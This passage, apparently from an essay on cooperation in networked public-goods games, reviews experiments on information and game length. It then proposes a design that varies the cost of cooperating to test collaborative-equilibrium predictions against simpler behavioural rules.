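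Nevertheless, cooperation did not differ significantly between groups with more and less information. It was slightly lower with more information in one set of sessions and slightly higher in the other. Corten and colleagues suggest that people may learn from past results instead of thinking ahead, or that occasional mistakes may set off more punishment when everybody can see them. Either would also be a problem for collaborative equilibria. An earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues found more cooperation with extra information, but Corten and colleagues note that it reported no significance tests.

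All these experiments lasted between 10 and 80 rounds. The players in Suri and Watts's games knew that the tenth round was the last, so threats should not have influenced fully rational players. The Spanish students knew only that there would be roughly 50 to 70 rounds, which is closer to the theory's assumption but still rules out very long games. A decline in cooperation over time could therefore mean that threats failed, that players were anticipating the end, or that they were learning how the game worked.

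### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would keep the network fixed and change only the cost, so that X takes values below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2. For example, 40 people could have four neighbours each, and a cooperator would pay 8, 12, 18 or 22 cents to give every neighbour 10 cents (X = 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 or 2.2). After each round the game would continue with probability δ = 0.95, so it would last 20 rounds on average and nobody would know which round was the last. At this δ, the theory requires one punisher when the cost is 8 cents, two when it is 12 or 18 cents, and three when it is 22 cents.

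Once cooperation has settled, a computer takes over one randomly chosen player and defects from then on. The researchers tell everyone beforehand that this can happen. They then observe which neighbours stop cooperating in the next round. If a player's four neighbours had all been cooperating, the explanations predict the following chance that she stops:

| Cost X | Punishers γ | Collaborative equilibrium | Cooperate unless it means a loss |
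|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.8 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 3 | 75% | 0% |

In the last column, a player keeps cooperating because the three neighbours who still cooperate give her more than she pays. People who respond in proportion to the number of cooperating neighbours would be somewhat more likely to stop cooperating after a defection, whatever the cost, but it would not matter which neighbour had defected. Their behaviour should also change more when the cost rises from 1.2 to 1.8 than when it rises from 0.8 to 1.2, because the increase is larger. A collaborative equilibrium implies that behaviour jumps at costs of 1 and 2 and does not change in between.

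These percentages are averages over neighbours, so the researchers would also need to know which neighbours a player watches. Before each round, they could ask her to mark the neighbours whose defection would make her stop cooperating, and hold her to her answer if one of them defects. Collaborative equilibria require each cooperator to mark γ neighbours, and if Ann marks Ben, Ben must mark Ann. Some groups should play without this question, in case it prompts players to make their cooperation depend on particular neighbours.

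Researchers could test the critical mass by repeating the experiment in separate groups of five, where everyone also has four neighbours. At a cost of 2.2, any four people in such a group can cooperate without the fifth. The original network can be chosen to have no such small groups, so that cooperation there needs many people at once. The theory then predicts that clustering will affect cooperation at a cost of 2.2 but make little difference at 0.8.
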